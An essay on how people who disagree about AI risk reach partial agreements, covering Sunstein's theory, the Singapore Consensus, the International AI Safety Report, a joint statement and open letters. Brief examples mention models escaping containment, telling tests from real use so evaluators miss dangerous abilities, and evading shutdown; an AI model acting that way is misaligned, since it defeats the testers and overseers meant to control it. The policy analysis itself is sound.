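Atmospheric scientists supported the ozone treaty's limits on CFCs to protect the ozone layer, while DuPont supported them partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. People who disagree about the danger of AI may likewise be able to support the same tests, research or laws while still arguing about the risk of extinction.

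The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on what to do, and perhaps on a modest reason for doing it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think we have duties to nature itself, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but all can vote for the same law. Sunstein wanted to explain how judges with very different moral beliefs decide many cases together, quickly, and without attacking one another's convictions.

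People can also agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, for instance, but people are divided about abortion. American legislators have often relied on this kind of agreement to create regulatory agencies, demanding rules that are "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety" and letting other people decide later what the words mean. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such vagueness crucial to writing constitutions. But two people who agree only that AI should be "safe" don't know what the other will support. Agreeing on a specific measure, such as requiring an outside laboratory to test every new model before its release, would settle at least part of that question.

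### Two people and one security test

Suppose a bank's fraud investigator and a researcher who fears losing control of AI are deciding whether to support independent security tests of a new model, which would cost $10 million. The investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the testers will find a flaw through which criminals could otherwise hijack the model and steal $100 million, so she expects the tests to prevent $30 million in losses. The researcher hardly thinks about fraud. He believes that the same flaws could help a model break out of its containment, and that fixing them would lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which makes the tests worth $100 million to him. Both support the tests because both estimates exceed the cost, though each may find the other's reason silly.

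Their agreement has limits. If the tests cost $50 million, the investigator will stop supporting them. The two may also want different tests. She would examine the finished product with its safeguards switched on, since that is what criminals will attack. He would examine the model earlier, inside the company and without safeguards, because it might escape before the company releases it.

They would disagree about a six-month delay that costs $1 billion, even though neither has changed their views since they agreed on the tests. The investigator might expect the delay to prevent another $30 million of fraud, so she would oppose it. If the researcher thinks it would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 1,000, he values it at $10 billion and would support it.

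### Present harms and future ones

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements to AI policy. They wanted researchers who emphasise present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those who emphasise the dangers of more advanced systems. They think such agreements are suitable when a dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon but the sides share a practical problem that can't wait.

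They suggest several areas where people who disagree about the danger could support the same work. Campaigners on both sides had already worked together for years on rules for military AI. Both sides might also accept limits on surveillance and manipulation tools, some because these tools violate people's privacy now, others because a future regime might use them to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas support their case with two historical examples. In 2003 two prominent scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, quarrelled in public about nanotechnology. Stix and Maas think this reduced the field to a caricature and made it miss a chance to influence policy. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals, and helped prepare the way for the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. But the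 examples are hand-picked, and both governments had military reasons to sign the treaty. The examples suggest that unity can help a group of experts, but they don't show how much it helps.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose may collapse without warning, because the parties never worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They worry most that the parties will stop arguing about their principles but agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", rather than on a policy such as a certification scheme with named tests.

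### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has since organised one of the largest attempts to find common ground. At a conference in April 2025, researchers from many countries drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. A second conference in May 2026 led to an updated version, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from government safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea.

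The organisers dealt with disagreement mainly by narrowing the subject. The writers started from existing reviews of the field, sent a draft to all participants, and revised it over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement. They left out policy. The resulting research agenda covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after deployment, and preparing society for failures. Preparing society became a separate area in 2026 because the contributors thought a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough.

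Parts of this agenda fit Sunstein's pattern well. For example, the contributors want better filters for training data. People worried about child abuse images want filters to remove them, and people worried about biological weapons want filters to remove dangerous laboratory methods. Both groups also want safeguards that users can't easily strip out of openly released models.

The contributors also looked for "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share without giving up much of an advantage. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. One candidate is hardware that would let a company or country prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets.

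The Singapore Consensus commits no money and does not rank its main areas. The contributors identified urgent research in each of seven fields, from child safety to loss of control, but did not rank the fields. They acknowledged disagreeing about how to prioritise the research.

This is a common difficulty. Sunstein quotes Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explaining why the commission that wrote America's sentencing guidelines relied on past practice instead of working everything out afresh. Breyer said that if you ranked all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and asked your friends to do the same, the lists wouldn't match.

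Voting doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that three funders rank cybersecurity, child safety and loss of control as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | Cybersecurity | Child safety | Loss of control |
| Funder B | Child safety | Loss of control | Cybersecurity |
| Funder C | Loss of control | Cybersecurity | Child safety |

Two of the three funders prefer cybersecurity to child safety, two prefer child safety to loss of control, and two prefer loss of control to cybersecurity. All three could sign a document listing these as priorities, but they could not decide by majority vote where to spend the next dollar, because each option loses to one of the others.

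An unranked list can still show a funder which problems specialists consider open, but the funder could also use it to justify almost any grant for technical safety research. The contributors themselves doubt that research is the main bottleneck. They note that researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the previous year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to make companies do it. More agreement about research would not have prevented those incidents.

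### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is an attempt to agree on evidence. A panel nominated by governments advised Bengio and colleagues, with members from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The countries included China but not the United States, although American companies reviewed a draft.

The contributors held a wide range of views. The writers included Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, and Charlotte Stix, who had proposed incompletely theorized agreements for AI five years earlier. Geoffrey Hinton and Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers.

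Contributors did not have to agree with every sentence of the report. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft, and the writers made the changes they thought appropriate. Yoshua Bengio, the chair, had ultimate responsibility for the text. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor or government. Kapoor's name on it is therefore evidence that he found the exercise worthwhile, but not that he accepts its account of every risk.

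The writers sometimes accommodated disagreement by describing several possible futures. They think AI progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who thinks it impossible can both accept that description, though it won't help a government choose between their views.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench useless rules, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They offer officials better information for facing this dilemma, but don't recommend specific policies or say when to act. Some of their findings matter whatever one thinks about the risk of extinction. For example, models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability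 before release.

The 2026 report is also narrower than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The new edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a UN panel. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives researchers who care most about discrimination less reason to see the report as theirs.

The two documents are also not independent evidence of agreement. Bengio chaired the report and sat on the steering committee in Singapore, several other people worked on both, and the writers in Singapore drew on the report for their draft.

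### Opponents who wrote a joint statement

Kapoor and Narayanan went further in November 2025, when they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon far surpasses people. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

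They all consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let it control nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They want the law to make developers disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. They also support stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and more technical expertise in government.

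The statement is much more specific than a call for responsible AI. It also overlaps with SB 53, the disclosure law that California had passed two months earlier. The statement came too late to help pass the law, but the overlap suggests that opponents can agree on transparency as a policy.

They still disagreed about how soon AI will match the best people at virtually everything. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also disagreed about what would keep very capable systems under control. Kapoor and Narayanan trusted safeguards that work even if alignment fails, such as limits on what an AI system may do. The others expected such safeguards to fail against superhuman AI, so they considered solving alignment essential.

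Some of their disputes affect decisions now. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, rejects the idea that society should give "speculative" risks a low priority or avoid preparing for risks that are not yet immediate. A government that accepts this criticism would spend money differently today from one that doesn't, even if both support audits.

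The joint statement also covers only a limited period. Its authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until it can match the best people, and that it would stop being normal if such a system came into use within the next decade. Their shared proposals are for the time before that. They did not propose a pause, or a ban on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has explained why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The joint statement didn't require one, since nobody had to give up a forecast to sign it.

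### What people would put their names to

Three open letters show how support changes with what people are asked to endorse. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

| Letter | What it asked for | Response from the heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Few signed, though Elon Musk did |
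| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence before a broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support | No head of an American frontier developer signed |

Bengio signed all three statements. The heads of the largest companies signed only the one that included no call for them to stop anything. They were not necessarily hypocrites for refusing to sign the others, since people can believe in the danger and doubt that a pause would help, as Amodei did in 2023. Signing does not guarantee restraint either, since Musk signed the pause letter and announced his own AI company that July.

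People who agree on very little else signed the 2025 statement, including Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. But the statement is closer to the vaguer kind of agreement that Sunstein described, because it does not define superintelligence precisely enough for a law.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks it is right to agree on a ban first and define its terms later. He points out that legislators worked out who counts as a child, and what counts as pornography, only after people had agreed to ban child pornography. But people already had a fairly clear idea of what they wanted to ban. With superintelligence, the definition determines which of today's research must stop, so the signatories could easily disagree once someone drafts the law.

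Tegmark uses the letters to divide the safety field into two camps. One wants to build superintelligence safely and argues that someone will build it anyway, so it should be their own company or country. The other doesn't want anyone to race to build it. He says the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for new medicines.

Tegmark himself belongs to the second camp, and his institute organised two of the letters. Many people in the first camp would describe their own motives more generously than he does. His division also fits some people badly. Amodei runs a company that builds frontier models and did not sign in 2025, but in 2026 he asked for a law that would make every developer wait before using a new model in its research. In an informal poll of 39 people in the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety has drawn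 many of its staff and donors, 13% wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if AI reached a particular threshold, and 31% preferred other regulation. The poll is too small to measure opinion in the movement, but it shows that some people hold positions between Tegmark's two.

Signature counts can also understate support. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed the 2025 statement if he hadn't feared the effect on his career. Tegmark invited employees to promise to sign if, say, five or ten of their colleagues did too, which meant nobody had to go first. Many employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" the following July, although it proposed much less than a ban.

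### Specialists who disagreed about the remedy

The field was divided before the 2025 statement. The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* took place between March 2023 and February 2024, before AI agents could do much, so they are now mainly of historical interest. All 17 specialists interviewed took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, but they disagreed about what to do.

Six were enthusiastic about interpretability research, but two had doubts. Four favoured testing models from the outside. Ajeya Cotra thought that such tests could provide up to 85% of what the field needed, and that researchers might not have time to wait for a breakthrough in interpretability. Evan Hubinger thought that only looking inside a model could rule out deception. A funder can pay for both kinds of research despite this disagreement, and may benefit from the variety.

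Some of their other disagreements prevent them from supporting the same work. Nora Belrose worried more about extreme inequality than about an AI takeover, so she wanted companies to release their models openly. Another specialist saw the misuse of open models as an existential threat. A government can't both encourage and restrict the release of the same model. Three interviewees thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake, while one supported it. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad for the world.

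These numbers include only the people who happened to raise each point. The interviewer also failed to get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff would probably have supported stopping.

The interviews also contain some good evidence of common ground. Adam Gleave argued that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, since both groups want independent audits and want companies to meet safety criteria before releasing a model. He added that stopping a language model from producing toxic text is a good exercise in alignment. In a summary, the interviewer compared the two groups to environmentalists who care about birds and environmentalists who care about sea levels, because they have different priorities but far more in common with each other than with an oil company.

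### Useful work, or a way to avoid the hard choice?

People who disagree about the danger have supported a good deal of the same work, including the American testing centre CAISI and California's SB 53. The large consensus documents are harder to credit for this shared support. Nobody has shown that the Singapore Consensus redirected money, and its 2026 contributors still complained that investment in AI capabilities was outpacing investment in safety.

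Neither these documents nor the joint statement settles whether to slow development, so a company can endorse all three and keep racing. But it would probably keep racing without them too, so they do harm only if they lead governments to believe that someone has already dealt with the problem.

Some of the shared research could make a slowdown easier later. For example, people who disagree about whether rivals should make a pact can still support research on how to verify one. Better tests would also help with what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a specific precaution if its model has a specific dangerous ability.

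Disagreement about the danger can make an if-then commitment easier to reach. Suppose that an immediate pause would cost a company $10 billion, and that the company sees only a 1% chance that testers will find that its model can evade shutdown. A promise to pause only if testers find that ability has an expected cost of $100 million. The company might well make that promise to avoid a stricter law that would certainly cost it $500 million. An official who puts the chance at 50% would also welcome the promise, because she thinks it has an even chance of leading to a pause.

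The company must also trust the tests. If it expects an additional 10% chance of a false alarm, the expected cost rises to $1.1 billion, and it will prefer the stricter law. Sceptics and worried people therefore have a practical reason to work on the tests together before anyone knows the results.

If the testers do find the dangerous ability, the company faces the hard choice again. Keeping the promise would cost it $10 billion, so it has a strong incentive to dispute the result or rewrite the commitment. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues report that most such measures are still voluntary. A sceptical company that signed because it never expected to pause is the most likely to back out, unless a law or contract binds it.
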